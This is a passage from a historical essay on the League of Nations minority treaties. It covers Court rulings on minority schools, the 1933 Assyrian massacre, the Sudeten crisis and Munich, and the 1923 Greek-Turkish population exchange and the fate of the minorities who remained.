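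Poland complied poorly with the two rulings. It had rejected the 172 children after a binding judgment. A child who failed the test at seven was ten or eleven by the time of the second ruling, and it is unclear how many of the sixty then got places. The compromise of November 1934 brought back language tests, which gave Poland back some of what it had lost in court.

### What makes a group a community

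In 1919 Greece and Bulgaria signed a convention on voluntary emigration between them, which also covered the property of "communities". In its opinion on the Greco-Bulgarian Communities of 31 July 1930, the Court defined a community as a group of people in a particular place who share a race, religion, language and traditions. A sense of solidarity unites them, and they aim to preserve their traditions and worship, bring up their children in them and help one another. The definition does not require official recognition, so a group could be a community even if a government declined to register it. The opinion clarified a term and did not find any government in breach, so there is little compliance to assess.

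Five years later the Court repeated this definition, with its emphasis on bringing up children, in a case about Greek schools in Albania.

### Albania closes every private school

Albania's October 1921 declaration to the League Council closely followed the Polish treaty. Article 5 promised minorities "the same treatment and security in law and in fact" as other Albanians and, "in particular", an "equal right" to run schools and other institutions at their own expense. Under Ottoman rule, Orthodox children in Albania had generally gone to Greek schools. In 1933 Albania amended its constitution to reserve education to the state and close all private schools, whoever ran them.

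According to the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Minority Schools in Albania* (1935), Albania told League officials as early as 1923 that it was drafting such a law and considered it compatible with Article 5. The officials reported this to the Council in 1924, which took no decision. The Council acted only after petitions arrived about the closures of 1933. In January 1935 it asked the Court whether a ban that covered the majority as well as the minority could breach Article 5.

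Albania argued that an equal right meant the same right as everyone else's. Since other Albanians could no longer have private schools, it said, the Greek minority had no right to them either, and letting it keep them would be a privilege. Greece replied that Article 5 was meant to guarantee the minority's freedom to educate its children, and that identical rules for groups with different needs would produce only the appearance of equality.

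The Court ruled against Albania on 6 April 1935, by eight votes to three. It began by stating that the minority treaties aimed to make members of minorities equal to other citizens and to give them the means to preserve their own character. The Court considered these aims inseparable, because a minority that had to give up its own institutions would not be truly equal.

Article 4 of the declaration already gave all Albanians equality before the law, so the Court reasoned that the words "in law and in fact" in Article 5 had to add something. It explained that equality in law rules out discrimination, but equality in fact "may involve the necessity of different treatment" where people's situations differ. The ban on private schools had unequal effects because Albanian-speaking families still had state schools designed for them, while Greek-speaking families lost schools that suited them and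 might get nothing comparable.

On this reading, the "equal right" was a minimum. The minority would always be entitled to its own schools, and would also receive any wider rights granted to the majority. The Court reasoned that if "equal" allowed the state to abolish the right for everyone, the state could use the word against the people the article protected.

A weak point in the Court's reasoning is that it found inequality in fact without examining how well Albania's state schools served Greek children. Albania had submitted evidence about these schools, including lists of villages where teachers used only Greek. The Court called this evidence irrelevant because a separate article required state schools to teach in minority languages, in addition to the right to private schools. That follows from the structure of the declaration.

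### The dissent

The three dissenters were Sir Cecil Hurst, the Court's British president, Rostworowski, and Demetre Negulesco of Romania. They argued that a right can be called equal only by comparison with someone else's. If the minority could keep its schools whatever happened to other people's, its right was unconditional rather than equal. In their view, "equality in fact" required officials to apply the same rules to the minority in practice as well as on paper, but did not authorize different rules. They objected to "an elusive search after a perfect equilibrium".

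The drafting history supported the dissenters. In 1921 Greece had proposed a clause giving minorities in Albania the right to their own schools, without the word "equal", but the text the League adopted included it. Clemenceau's 1919 letter to Paderewski had described the matching article of the Polish treaty as a protection against discrimination and did not mention an unconditional right to schools. The majority answered that the League had simply used its standard wording and that Albania had not contested the Greek proposal. The dissenters did not accept this, because Albania had replied only that equal treatment already existed.

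The dissenters also pointed out that a state might have good reasons for wanting control of all education, and that the declaration gave judges no standard for weighing those reasons against the minority's interests.

The dissenters seem to have the better case on the wording, but the majority opinion is more convincing about the consequences. If Albania was right, a government that wanted to eliminate minority schools could close all private schools with little effect on the majority population, whose children would still learn in their own language at the state's expense. The right to private schools would then be least secure under the governments most hostile to it. The majority opinion's principle also had a precedent in the German settlers' case, although the Polish law of 1920 had singled out one group much more clearly than Albania's ban did.

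Meta, in *The Albanian-Greek Relations After The Hague Court Decision (April-August 1935)*, reports that officials and the public were enthusiastic in Greece and discontented in Albania. An inventory of League files, *Minorities*, shows that the Council discussed the matter again in September 1935 and that Albania sent it new school regulations in December, so the opinion did produce a formal response. It is uncertain how many Greek private schools reopened and how freely they could work.

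### The land reform case that Germany dropped

In 1933 Germany sued Poland over Poland's land reform. Large landowners held almost half the country, and the reform was meant to break up their estates to benefit small farmers. The reform's terms were general, but it worked differently in the eastern and western provinces, and local land offices had wide discretion. The German government complained that officials in the west were taking small and medium-sized German estates while sparing large Polish ones. Deciding the case would have meant applying the settlers' ruling to one of Poland's most important social policies.

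The Court never ruled on the case. Germany announced in October 1933 that it was leaving the League, and was soon seeking an understanding with Poland. It withdrew the suit, and the Court closed the case on 2 December. The German landowners' position had not changed, and any other member of the Council could have brought the same complaint, but none did.

On the same day, after Berlin and Warsaw had reached an agreement, the Court closed Germany's suit on behalf of the Prince of Pless, a Silesian landowner and mine owner who was fighting the Polish tax authorities. According to Motta, the agreement did not last, and Poland sequestered the prince's businesses in August 1934. By then Germany was much less interested in defending him.

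For several years, the Germans in Poland at least had a state willing to sue for them. No state ever sued for the Ukrainians of Eastern Galicia or the Jews of Poland and Romania, although the treaties gave them the same protection.

### What a court could add to the League's guarantee

An accused government could veto a resolution in the Council, but a majority of judges could rule against it in the Court. In every dispute with Poland or Albania described here that the judges decided, they ruled at least partly against the government. The rulings also settled what the treaties meant. For example, after 1923 Poland could no longer claim that a law was fair merely because it did not mention Germans.

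This made it easier for other governments to act, because a Council member could urge Poland to obey a judgment without making an accusation of its own, which Balfour had thought governments would be reluctant to do. But a judgment did not give Britain or Italy any greater interest in a school in Katowice. If a state ignored a judgment, the League's Covenant required the Council to propose what to do, which returned the problem to the same governments. Germany and Poland negotiated after most of the rulings, and the minority received what the two governments agreed on.

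Some of these limits came from the system's design. Individuals could bring claims to the Arbitral Tribunal in Upper Silesia, and Conway notes that the convention gave the tribunal's decisions precedence over conflicting judgments of national courts. With a similar right, the parents of the sixty children could have sued in 1929 without waiting for the Council. But Germany and Poland would have had to agree to such a court, and they had not even agreed to be bound by Calonder's opinions.

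## The end of the League system and Germany's use of minority claims, 1933 to 1939

In August 1933, the Iraqi army killed hundreds of Assyrians, most of them unarmed. Iraq had promised to protect its minorities when it joined the League of Nations ten months earlier. The Assyrians were Christians who had fought on the Allied side in the First World War, and many were refugees from mountains that now belonged to Turkey. Britain governed Iraq under a League mandate until 1932, and in the 1920s many Assyrian men served in the levies, a force under British command that helped Britain control the country.

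To end its mandate over Iraq, Britain had to convince the League that an independent Iraq would treat its minorities well. In 1931 Sir Francis Humphrys, the British High Commissioner, assured the Permanent Mandates Commission, the League body that supervised mandates, that if Iraq proved unworthy of confidence, "the moral responsibility must rest with His Majesty's Government". The Archbishop of Canterbury told the House of Lords he was certain that such assurances had directly influenced the League's decision (Hansard, 1936).

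### The Assyrians of Iraq

The Assyrians wanted their future settled before Iraq joined the League. In June 1932 the men of the levies gave a month's notice. According to petitions from the Assyrian patriarch, Mar Shimun, printed in the League of Nations' *Protection of Minorities in Iraq* (1933), Humphrys made promises that persuaded them to stay, and the patriarch went to Geneva to plead for a settlement. The League put the question off until it had admitted Iraq in October. The Mandates Commission then reported that the Assyrians were living in misery and needed land where they could settle as a "homogeneous group", but the mandate it had supervised was already over.

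On 15 December 1932 the Council followed the Commission's advice and rejected the Assyrians' demand for autonomy. It noted Iraq's intention to settle them, as far as possible, in "homogeneous units". Mar Shimun complained that the change from one group to several units would let the government scatter his people. The powers had made a similar mistake with Romania in 1880, when they granted recognition before securing the minority's position.

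The Iraqi government had its own fears about the Assyrians. Their patriarch, Mar Shimun, claimed political as well as religious authority over them, and a former levy officer with about 200 armed men was urging them to refuse the government's settlement scheme. Ministers called Mar Shimun to Baghdad and detained him there in June 1933 after he refused to sign a pledge limiting his authority.

In July several hundred Assyrians crossed into French-ruled Syria. The French sent them back, and on 4 August the Assyrians fought Iraqi troops at the border. Historians disagree about who fired first. The Iraqi army then rounded up and shot Assyrian men across the surrounding region. At Simele on 11 August, soldiers killed villagers and refugees after officials had told them they would be safe there. British estimates of the total dead go up to about 600, while Assyrian estimates run into the thousands.

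Britain pressed King Faisal to punish the killers at once. But Humphrys warned the British prime minister that pressing too hard could make the king's position impossible, according to the India Office Records' *Iraq. The Assyrian Crisis* (1933). Iraqis regarded the Assyrians as the aggressors, and Humphrys agreed. Faisal died in September. Bakr Sidqi, the general who had led the campaign, was soon promoted and became a national hero.

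Mar Shimun smuggled petitions out through friends because the police were reading his mail, and he apologised to the League for not using the proper channels. Mexico, the Irish Free State and Norway had the case placed on the Council's agenda, and on 14 October 1933 the Council set up a committee. Anthony Eden told Parliament that the committee's first duty was to find somewhere outside Iraq for the Assyrians who wished to leave (Hansard, 1933). Iraq meanwhile provided extra police and paid for relief and rebuilding, and British officers in its service supervised the work.

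Britain now treated its responsibility as shared with every other League member, and in November 1933 Lord Hailsham, speaking for the government, refused to accept any separate liability. Hailsham had a legal case because Humphrys had spoken only of moral responsibility, but the League had relied on that statement when it let Britain give up the mandate.

The search for a new home for the Assyrians moved from Brazil to British Guiana and then to the Ghab, a marshy valley in Syria. The Archbishop said the Syrian plan would cost an estimated £1,140,000 for about 21,000 people. Britain eventually offered £250,000 if Iraq paid the same. The Council abandoned the plan in July 1936, although several thousand Assyrians had by then settled elsewhere in Syria. Those still in Iraq were left with the declaration that had failed to protect them in 1933. According to a League of Nations resolution, the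 Council later wound up its committee and noted Iraq's statement that the Assyrians would again be "an ordinary national minority".

### The demand for equal obligations

On the day the Council set up the Assyrian committee, Germany announced that it was leaving the League. It gave the disarmament talks as its reason, but other governments had also criticised its treatment of Jews at that autumn's Assembly. Germany was the only state that had ever sued over minority rights, and after it left, no state on the Council had a strong interest in using the procedure.

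The states bound by the treaties had been trying for years to extend them to all states. Latvia proposed a study of general rules in 1922, and Lithuania asked in 1925 for a convention covering all League members. Poland took over the campaign in the 1930s. According to the United Nations, the Assembly rejected all these proposals. It also took no action on Haiti's proposal for a convention on the rights of all human beings.

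The states bound by the treaties argued that they were no less civilised than other states, many of which had minorities too, and that if the system was good, it should apply everywhere. Their opponents replied that the treaties were a response to the special circumstances of 1919, and that extending them would create "an artificial problem" in countries which had no minorities or had long since come to terms with them.

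That reply might have been adequate for Denmark, but it hardly fitted Italy, which had closed the German schools of South Tyrol in the 1920s and banned even private lessons in German. The objection to a general convention was more persuasive as a prediction, because governments that had refused supervision in 1919 were unlikely to accept it in 1934, and a failed conference could discredit the existing treaties.

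In September 1934 Poland asked the Assembly to call a conference within six months on giving every minority in the world the same protection. JTA's *Minor Powers Amaze League by Their Stand* reports that Yugoslavia, also speaking for Czechoslovakia and Romania, supported the plan, as did Turkey, Argentina, Albania and Iraq. The Netherlands wanted to limit it to Europe, Sweden wanted a study, and Canada was opposed. Iraq had already promised this protection to its Assyrians, but its army had killed Assyrians a year earlier.

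### Poland's declaration of 13 September 1934

On 13 September, before the vote, the Polish foreign minister, Józef Beck, told the Assembly that until a general system existed, Poland would refuse all cooperation with international bodies in supervising its treatment of minorities. He added that Polish law would continue to protect the minorities.

Poland acted when it did because the Soviet Union was about to join the League with a permanent seat on the Council, and could have raised complaints for the Ukrainians and Belarusians in eastern Poland. Poland also had less to fear from Germany, with which it had signed a declaration of non-aggression that January. Chałupczak notes that the organised Poles in Germany then stopped pressing their own claims at the League, on the Polish foreign ministry's advice.

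Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, answered the next day that no state could release itself from such obligations by acting alone, according to *League of Nations*, a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. Louis Barthou of France supported him but spoke as Poland's friend and ally. He said he could not believe that Beck meant to threaten the League or present it with an accomplished fact (also in Papers Past). The journalist Herman Bernstein wrote more bluntly that Poland had repudiated its signature.

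Simon was legally right, and any Council member could still have taken Poland to the Permanent Court, but none did. Ukrainian villagers could still write to the League after 1934, but the Polish government would no longer answer.

### Romania takes citizenship away

At the end of 1937 King Carol of Romania appointed a government under Octavian Goga, an antisemitic nationalist. In January 1938 the government decreed a review of Jewish citizenship. Jews had to prove their right to it with documents that many could not obtain in time. Goga lost office in February, but Carol, who then ruled without parliament, kept the decree. By the end of 1939 more than 225,000 Jews had lost their citizenship, over a third of those whose cases the authorities examined.

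Romania's decree undercut the automatic citizenship in the treaty of 1919. The government claimed to be removing people who had entered illegally or used false papers. Some of Romania's Jews were recent immigrants, but the review made everyone prove their claim to citizenship again, and it caught large numbers of people whom the treaty protected.

Jewish organisations abroad petitioned the League that January and asked for urgent treatment. The League handled the petitions under its ordinary confidential procedure, and the Council never ruled on them. Britain and France warned the Romanian government privately. The economic disruption caused by Goga's measures hastened his fall, and the warnings may have done so too, but they did not get the decree repealed.

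### Why no guarantor acted

In all three cases the guarantors needed the government they would have had to confront. Britain had air bases in Iraq and an interest in its oil. France counted on the Polish army to threaten Germany from the east, and in 1938 Britain and France wanted to keep Romania and its oil out of Germany's hands. The minorities had nothing comparable to offer. The guarantors now had more to lose by acting, and their stake in protecting the minorities remained small.

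The burden of enforcement cannot fully explain why Britain and France did not act. A suit at The Hague over Romanian citizenship would have required neither troops nor sanctions, and the treaty text was clear. They were evidently unwilling to risk even a public quarrel with Romania.

The League's authority had also collapsed by then. Its members had failed to reverse Japan's 1931 seizure of Manchuria, and their sanctions had not stopped Italy from conquering Ethiopia in 1935–36. The Romanian government had little reason to expect countries that would not save a fellow member from conquest to be firm over citizenship papers.

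### Stresemann and the Germans abroad

Germany was the one great power with a constant interest in minorities, because millions of Germans lived under foreign governments. Gustav Stresemann, foreign minister from 1923 to 1929, wanted to protect them and to change the border with Poland. In a private letter to the former crown prince in September 1925, he listed the protection of ten to twelve million Germans abroad among his main tasks. The next was to recover Danzig and the Polish Corridor, the strip of territory that separated East Prussia from the rest of Germany.

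The German government secretly subsidised German farms, schools and newspapers in Poland, partly to keep people from leaving. Hundreds of thousands had already gone, and each departure weakened Germany's case for moving the border.

When Germany joined the League in 1926, Stresemann gained a seat on the Council and a public platform. At a Council meeting in Lugano in December 1928, the Polish foreign minister, August Zaleski, accused the main German organisation in Polish Upper Silesia of endangering the peace. Stresemann banged his fist on the table and announced he would bring the whole minorities question before the Council, which led to the debates of 1929.

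Chałupczak argues that Germany increased the number of petitions that year partly to hurt Poland's chances of re-election to the Council. Poles in Germany responded with eight complaints. The Polish foreign ministry checked that none demanded anything Poland would be unwilling to grant its German minority, or opened a discussion of the border.

Both governments used petitions for propaganda, but Stresemann also worked within the League system. He refused to accept the Polish border as final, yet he signed a treaty with Poland to submit disputes to arbitration and made proposals that would have strengthened the League's supervision.

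Hitler had much less use for the League's supervision of minority rights. He took Germany out of the League and, after reaching an agreement with Poland, largely stopped complaining about the treatment of Germans there for almost five years. He had long since given up South Tyrol for the sake of an alliance with Italy.

### What the Sudeten Germans wanted

Czechoslovakia had more than three million ethnic German citizens, over a fifth of the population, most of them in the border regions known as the Sudetenland. These regions had belonged to Austria, never to the German state founded in 1871. In 1918 the Germans' representatives tried to join the regions to the new Austrian republic, but Czech troops occupied the area and no plebiscite was held. In March 1919 soldiers killed more than fifty people at demonstrations for self-determination.

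Czechoslovakia then treated its Germans well by the standards of the region. They voted freely and had their own schools and a university in Prague. They could use German with the authorities in court districts where they made up at least a fifth of the population. German parties joined the government in 1926, and in 1929 parties willing to work with the state won about three-quarters of the German vote.

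Germans in Czechoslovakia still had real complaints. They had lost state jobs because they did not speak enough Czech, and Czech policemen and officials replaced them in German towns. Land reform broke up estates in German areas and brought in Czech farmers. When the Depression ruined the glass and textile industries of the borderlands, Germans suffered far more than their share of the unemployment, while public contracts often went to Czech firms. In February 1937 the government promised the German parties that cooperated with it a fairer share of jobs and contracts, but it was slow to keep that promise.

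By then those parties had lost most of their voters. Konrad Henlein, a gymnastics teacher, had founded a new movement in October 1933. Renamed the Sudeten German Party, it won about two-thirds of the German vote in the 1935 election and more votes than any other party in the country. Henlein told British visitors and officials that he wanted only autonomy within Czechoslovakia. But he was taking money from Berlin, and in November 1937 he secretly wrote to Hitler that his party wanted to bring all of Bohemia, Moravia and Silesia into Germany, not just the Sudetenland.

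### From Karlsbad to Munich

Germany annexed Austria in March 1938. Two weeks later, on 28 March, Hitler received Henlein in Berlin and told him to make demands that the Czechoslovak government could not accept. Henlein summed up his instructions by saying that he must always ask for so much that nobody could satisfy him. Nobody who negotiated with Henlein that summer had seen the German foreign ministry's record of the talk, which survived the war.

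On 24 April, in the spa town of Karlsbad, Henlein announced eight demands:

1. Full equality between Germans and Czechs as peoples.
2. Legal recognition of the Sudeten Germans as a single body.
3. Fixed boundaries for the German area.
4. Full self-government within it.
5. Legal protection for Germans living outside it.
6. An end to the injustices done since 1918, and compensation for them.
7. German officials in the German area.
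8. Freedom to profess German nationality and the German world view.

The fifth demand and part of the sixth overlapped with the minority treaty. The second, third and fourth were for the national recognition and self-government that the treaty's drafters had withheld from the Germans in 1919. The "world view" in the eighth meant National Socialism, so accepting the programme would have created a Nazi-run territory along the German border, where Czechoslovakia's fortifications stood.

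In late May, after rumours of German troop movements, Czechoslovakia called up some reservists, and Britain and France warned Germany against an attack. Hitler was furious, and on 30 May he signed an order stating his decision to destroy Czechoslovakia by force, with preparations to be complete by 1 October.

The British government put its hopes in mediation. Lord Runciman, a former cabinet minister, arrived in Prague on 3 August, officially as a private person independent of all governments. He was mediating between the Czechoslovak government, which was under heavy pressure to concede, and the Sudeten German Party, which had orders not to settle. He could suggest terms but could not enforce them, and Britain promised nothing to either side if they agreed.

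Early in September President Edvard Beneš offered a plan that met nearly all of the Karlsbad demands. Henlein's negotiators needed a reason to refuse, and on 7 September they broke off talks over an incident in Moravská Ostrava, where a policeman had allegedly struck one of their deputies. Five days later Hitler demanded self-determination for the Sudeten Germans in a speech at Nuremberg, and riots broke out in the border towns. The government restored order with martial law. Henlein fled to Germany and called for the Sudetenland to join it.

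Runciman reported on 21 September. He considered Czech rule tactless and discriminatory, though not oppressive, and he accepted many of the complaints about officials, land and contracts. He blamed Henlein's party for ending the talks and thought Beneš's plan could have been the basis of a settlement, but he still recommended giving Germany the districts with large German majorities. By then the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, had accepted the principle of such a transfer in talks with Hitler, and Britain and France had forced it on Prague by warning that they would not fight if Prague refused.

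Hitler then raised his demands to include immediate occupation. On 30 September, at Munich, Britain, France, Germany and Italy agreed that German troops would march in from the next day. Czechoslovak diplomats waited in a hotel and received the terms afterwards. Germany gained about three million Germans and several hundred thousand Czechs. The agreement gave people six months to move across the new border but no minority rights if they stayed. It did promise an international guarantee for the rest of Czechoslovakia.

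### Danzig, Poland and the resettlement

In October 1938 Germany asked Poland for the return of Danzig and for a road and railway across the Corridor under German control. Danzig's people were overwhelmingly German, and a Nazi government had run the city since 1933 with a League High Commissioner present, so they had little need of protection from Polish rule. Poland refused. In April 1939 Hitler renounced the 1934 non-aggression declaration with Poland, and in May he told his generals that the dispute was about living space in the east, not Danzig.

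The Germans in Poland did have grievances. Land reform had taken a disproportionate share of their estates in the west, and as the crisis grew, Polish authorities closed German schools and clubs and arrested activists. Tens of thousands of Germans fled across the border in 1939. The German press exaggerated these events and invented others, and on 31 August SS men posing as Poles attacked a German radio station at Gleiwitz. After the invasion, Poles killed several thousand German civilians, at Bydgoszcz and elsewhere. Hitler's government had counted 5,437 dead and missing by February 1940, but that month it ordered officials to use the figure of 58,000.

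On 6 October 1939, Hitler announced a new policy of moving German minorities out of the countries where they lived. Germany signed agreements with Estonia and Latvia that month, and more than 60,000 Baltic Germans left within a few months, many for homes in western Poland from which the SS had expelled Poles and Jews. Estonia had allowed its Germans to run their own schools and cultural affairs since 1925, perhaps the most generous arrangement in Europe. Hitler moved the Baltic Germans because he had conceded the Baltic states to Stalin and wanted settlers for his conquests, not because of any ill-treatment.

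### Did the treaties give Hitler his pretext?

The minority treaties gave people rights inside the state where they lived, within its existing borders. Hitler used "self-determination" in 1938 to claim that a minority could leave that state and take its land with it. He made a third kind of claim in February 1938, that Germany could protect Germans anywhere, when he told the Reichstag that Germany would not abandon the ten million Germans in two neighbouring states. The treaties had been meant to replace this kind of protection with the League's.

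Hitler relied on the second and third claims, self-determination and a foreign state's right to protect minorities, neither of which depended on the treaties. The Sudeten Germans had demanded self-determination in 1918, before the treaties existed, and Russia had claimed to protect religious minorities in Poland in the eighteenth century. Germany was outside the League in 1938 and did not ask the Council or the Court to enforce Czechoslovakia's obligations. It wanted the territory, and a ruling on schools or public contracts would have been of little use.

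The states bound by the treaties had a better argument about propaganda. Poland complained that other states had used the system for defamation and political pressure without being bound by it themselves. (The United Nations study dates this statement to 1939, but its citation matches the 1934 debate.) Stresemann's 1929 campaign fits that description. The publicity may also have helped persuade people in Britain that Germans in the east were victims of an unjust peace, although the effect is hard to measure.

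The states also complained that separate schools stopped minorities from merging into the nation. South Tyrol, where Germans had no minority rights, did prove safer than Czechoslovakia, as one would expect if separate schools were the root of the trouble. But Italy had failed to turn the South Tyroleans into Italians. Hitler left them alone because he wanted Mussolini as an ally, and in 1939 he agreed to move them to Germany.

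The United Nations study concluded in 1947 that the treaties had clearly not caused Germany's will to conquer. It added that most members of minorities had been fairly calm and loyal until Nazi and Fascist propaganda raised the prospect of new borders. The voting figures in Czechoslovakia only partly support this, since unemployment also contributed greatly to Henlein's rise. The study is convincing on its main point, because Hitler's orders and private statements show that he intended to take Czechoslovakia and Poland for reasons unrelated to how those countries treated Germans.

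### Whether concessions could have prevented the crisis

In the 1920s, when most German voters supported parties that wanted to cooperate, Czechoslovakia could have appointed more German officials in German towns, funded public works in the glass and textile districts, and allowed some local self-government. It could have afforded these measures, and none of them would have endangered the state. They might have kept Henlein's party smaller and made it harder for him to speak for all the country's Germans. By 1938 it was too late, because Henlein had instructions to reject whatever Prague offered.

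A contented minority would not have changed Hitler's plans, but it could have changed how Britain and France responded. Many British politicians believed that the Sudeten Germans had been wronged in 1919, and were reluctant to go to war to keep them in Czechoslovakia. Military weakness and fear of another world war weighed at least as heavily, so better treatment of the minority might not have been enough to change the response. After German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939, Hitler could no longer claim to be uniting Germans, and sixteen days later Britain promised to defend Poland.

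## The Greek-Turkish population exchange of 1923 and the minorities left in place

On 30 January 1923 Greece and Turkey agreed to remove most of their minorities instead of promising to protect them. They signed the population exchange convention at the peace conference in Lausanne, Switzerland, six months before the peace treaty. Greece had occupied part of western Anatolia in 1919 with Allied support, and Turkish nationalist forces under Mustafa Kemal, later Atatürk, had driven its army out in 1922. An exchange is a drastic answer to the commitment problem, because a minority that has left no longer depends on the majority's promises.

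Article 1 of the *Convention Concerning the Exchange of Greek and Turkish Populations* (Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 1923) made the exchange compulsory for Turkish nationals of the Greek Orthodox religion and Greek nationals of the Muslim religion. They could not return to live in their old country without its government's permission. Language and personal loyalty did not affect who had to leave. Orthodox Christians from central Anatolia who spoke only Turkish had to go to Greece, and Greek-speaking Muslims from Crete had to go to Turkey.

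About 1.2 million Christians went to Greece, and between 355,000 and 400,000 Muslims went to Turkey. Most of the Christians had left before Greece and Turkey signed the convention. Koç University's *The Compulsory Population Exchange of 1923* recounts that they fled with the defeated Greek army in 1922 and that many died. Only about 190,000 left under the convention's arrangements. Under Article 3, the exchange also included everyone who had left since 18 October 1912, at the start of the Balkan Wars. For about a million Christians, the convention therefore made their flight permanent by taking away their right to return. Most of the Muslims were still living in Greece, and the convention forced them to leave.

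### Nansen's proposal and Curzon's objection

Fridtjof Nansen, the Norwegian explorer who was the League's High Commissioner for Refugees, went to the region in the autumn of 1922 to organise relief. The Allied representatives in Constantinople asked him to look into a population exchange. Turkey would discuss only a compulsory exchange and wanted it to include the Greeks of Constantinople. Nansen put the idea to the conference on 1 December. He admitted it would cause great hardship but thought delay would cause more, since Greece urgently needed houses and farmland for the refugees.

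Lord Curzon, the British foreign secretary, chaired the commission that dealt with the population exchange. According to Sfetas, in *The Legacy of the Treaty of Lausanne*, Curzon repeatedly told the delegates that they all viewed compulsory exchange with abhorrence. He called it "a thoroughly bad and vicious solution" and blamed Turkey for forcing it on the conference by driving people out. He still helped arrange it, because Turkey would not take the refugees back and no power was willing to make it.

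Greece could hardly absorb Constantinople's Greeks as well, and the Allies wanted to keep them in the city's trade. The conference let them stay, and in return let the Muslims stay in Western Thrace, a Greek region on the Turkish border.

### What happened to the property

A Mixed Commission of eleven members supervised the exchange: four Greeks, four Turks, and three people whom the League Council chose from countries that had been neutral in the First World War. The neutral members took turns as president. The Commission decided by majority, so the neutral members could settle disagreements between the Greeks and Turks, a power that Calonder never had over minority rights in Upper Silesia.

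Migrants could take their movable goods with them free of duty. The Commission was supposed to value their houses and land in gold, disregarding any earlier confiscation, and give each owner a statement of the sum due. The owner would then "in principle" receive property of the same value and kind in the new country. The two governments would add up all the claims, and the one that owed more would pay the difference. If the debt was large, the debtor government could spread it over twenty years by pledging revenues as security.

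A farmer from near Smyrna who had lost an olive grove could not sue Turkey for it, because Article 14 turned his claim into a debt between governments. The Commission made little progress with the individual valuations, and the two governments argued over the convention for years. *Relațiile dintre Grecia și Turcia (1923-1930)* (Arhire, 2025) follows these disputes up to the 1930 treaty of friendship. In June 1930 the two governments cancelled the claims against each other. Each kept the property migrants had left on its soil, and Greece agreed to pay £425,000 towards the remaining claims.

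The Greeks had probably left behind much more property than the Muslims, so many Greek refugees felt that their own government had given theirs away to secure peace. Greece paid them partial compensation and, with foreign loans and a League-sponsored commission, settled hundreds of thousands of them on the land. But the exchange had replaced a promise of fair treatment in Turkey with a promise of payment for what they had lost, and the refugees could not enforce either one.

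### Who was "established" in Constantinople

Article 2 exempted Greeks who were "already established" in Constantinople before 30 October 1918, the date of the Ottoman armistice. Turkey wanted its own residence laws to determine who qualified, which threatened people who had lived in the city for years without the right registration. In the autumn of 1924 the city authorities began expelling Greeks before the Mixed Commission had settled the question. They stopped on 21 October after the Commission's side protested, and Greece took the matter to the League Council the next day. The Commission then agreed unanimously to ask for an opinion from the Permanent Court.

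In its opinion of 21 February 1925, the Court held that being "established" was a matter of fact that depended on lasting residence. A Greek could stay if he lived within the city limits of 1912, had arrived from anywhere before the armistice, and had intended by then to remain for an extended period. Running a business or holding a long employment contract could show that intention.

The Court rejected the use of Turkish law partly because Greece would then have applied a different test in Western Thrace. Turkey objected that this infringed its sovereignty, and the Court replied that making binding treaties was itself an exercise of sovereignty. It also ruled that only the Mixed Commission, not the Turkish courts, could decide whether a particular person had to leave. Both governments accepted the opinion and later based an agreement on it.

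The opinion did not help Patriarch Constantine VI, the head of the Orthodox Church in the city, who had settled there after the armistice. Turkey had expelled him on 30 January, and the New Zealand Herald's *Dispute with Turkey* (1925) reported that Greece had appealed to the League, arguing that this broke the convention. The Court declined to consider the Patriarchate because the Council had not asked about it. Constantine resigned in May, Greece dropped its appeal, and the church elected a successor whom Turkey would accept.

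### The promises to those who stayed

Articles 37 to 45 of the Treaty of Lausanne protected the minorities that remained. They closely followed the Polish treaty, including the right to private schools and the League's guarantee. Article 37, reprinted in the Foundation of the Hellenic World's *The Treaty of Lausanne* (1923), ranked these protections above other Turkish laws. The minority rights covered only non-Muslims, so the Kurds got no minority status.

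Article 45 gave the Muslims in Greece the same rights that Turkey granted its non-Muslims. Greece also had its own minority treaty, reprinted in Pollitecon's *Australian Treaty Series*. Britain and France gave up in that treaty a right they had held since 1830 to protect religious liberty in Greece, because the League would now guarantee that liberty.

The Greeks of Imbros and Tenedos, two islands near the Dardanelles, were also exempt from the exchange. Article 14 of the *Treaty of Lausanne* (Milestone Documents) promised them local administration and a locally recruited police force. A 1927 Turkish law brought the islands under ordinary central administration and ended teaching in Greek. No member of the League Council took Turkey to the Court over the law. Most of the islands' Greeks eventually left.

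### Istanbul's Greeks after 1923

In November 1942 Turkey imposed a wealth tax, officially aimed at wartime profiteers. Local committees set each bill, and taxpayers could not appeal. The committees kept separate lists for Muslims and non-Muslims. Greeks, Armenians and Jews often had to pay, within weeks, several times as much as Muslims with similar businesses. The authorities auctioned the goods of people who could not pay and sent about 1,400 men to labour camps, where 21 died. The government abolished the tax in March 1944 after criticism from abroad.

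By then the League existed only in name. Greece was under enemy occupation, and Bulgaria controlled most of Western Thrace, so the Greek government could neither help Istanbul's Greeks nor threaten to retaliate.

On the night of 6 September 1955, crowds in Istanbul attacked Greek property after news that a bomb had damaged the house in Thessaloniki where Atatürk was born. They wrecked thousands of shops and homes and more than seventy churches. Estimates of the dead range from about a dozen to more than thirty. Turkey and Greece were then in dispute over the future of Cyprus. After a coup in 1960, a Turkish court found that the ousted government had instigated the riot.

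In 1964, after fighting broke out between Greeks and Turks on Cyprus, Turkey cancelled a 1930 agreement that let Greek citizens live in Turkey. It expelled about 12,000 of them from Istanbul and let them take only 20 kilograms of luggage and a small sum of money. Legally they were foreigners, not members of Turkey's Greek minority. But many had been born in the city and had married Turkish citizens, and another 30,000 or more people left with them. By the late 1970s fewer than 10,000 Greeks remained.

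The latest figures come from the Greek president, Konstantinos Tasoulas, who in November 2026 put the number of Greeks in Istanbul and the two islands at about 2,000, compared with 120,000 or more in 1923 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Greek president wraps up Istanbul visit amid push for Halki seminary*).

### The Muslims of Western Thrace

About 106,000 Muslims stayed in Western Thrace. Most of the minority speak Turkish, and others are Pomaks, who speak a Slavic language, or Roma. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye urges Greece to respect minority’s choice of muftis* puts the community at around 150,000 in 2026, while Greek estimates tend to be closer to 100,000 or 120,000.

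Even the higher figure implies heavy emigration, since natural growth of only 1 per cent a year would have turned 106,000 people into almost 300,000 by now. For decades officials made it hard for Muslims to buy land, obtain bank loans or get driving licences, until the government promised equal treatment in 1991.

Under Article 19 of its 1955 nationality code, Greece could also take citizenship away from a citizen "of non-Greek ethnic origin" who left the country without intending to return. Officials decided what the person had intended, usually without a hearing, and some people learned of the decision only when they tried to come home. About 60,000 people lost their citizenship under the article, most of them Muslims from Thrace. Greece repealed it in 1998 but did not automatically restore citizenship to those who had lost it.

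### Each minority as a hostage

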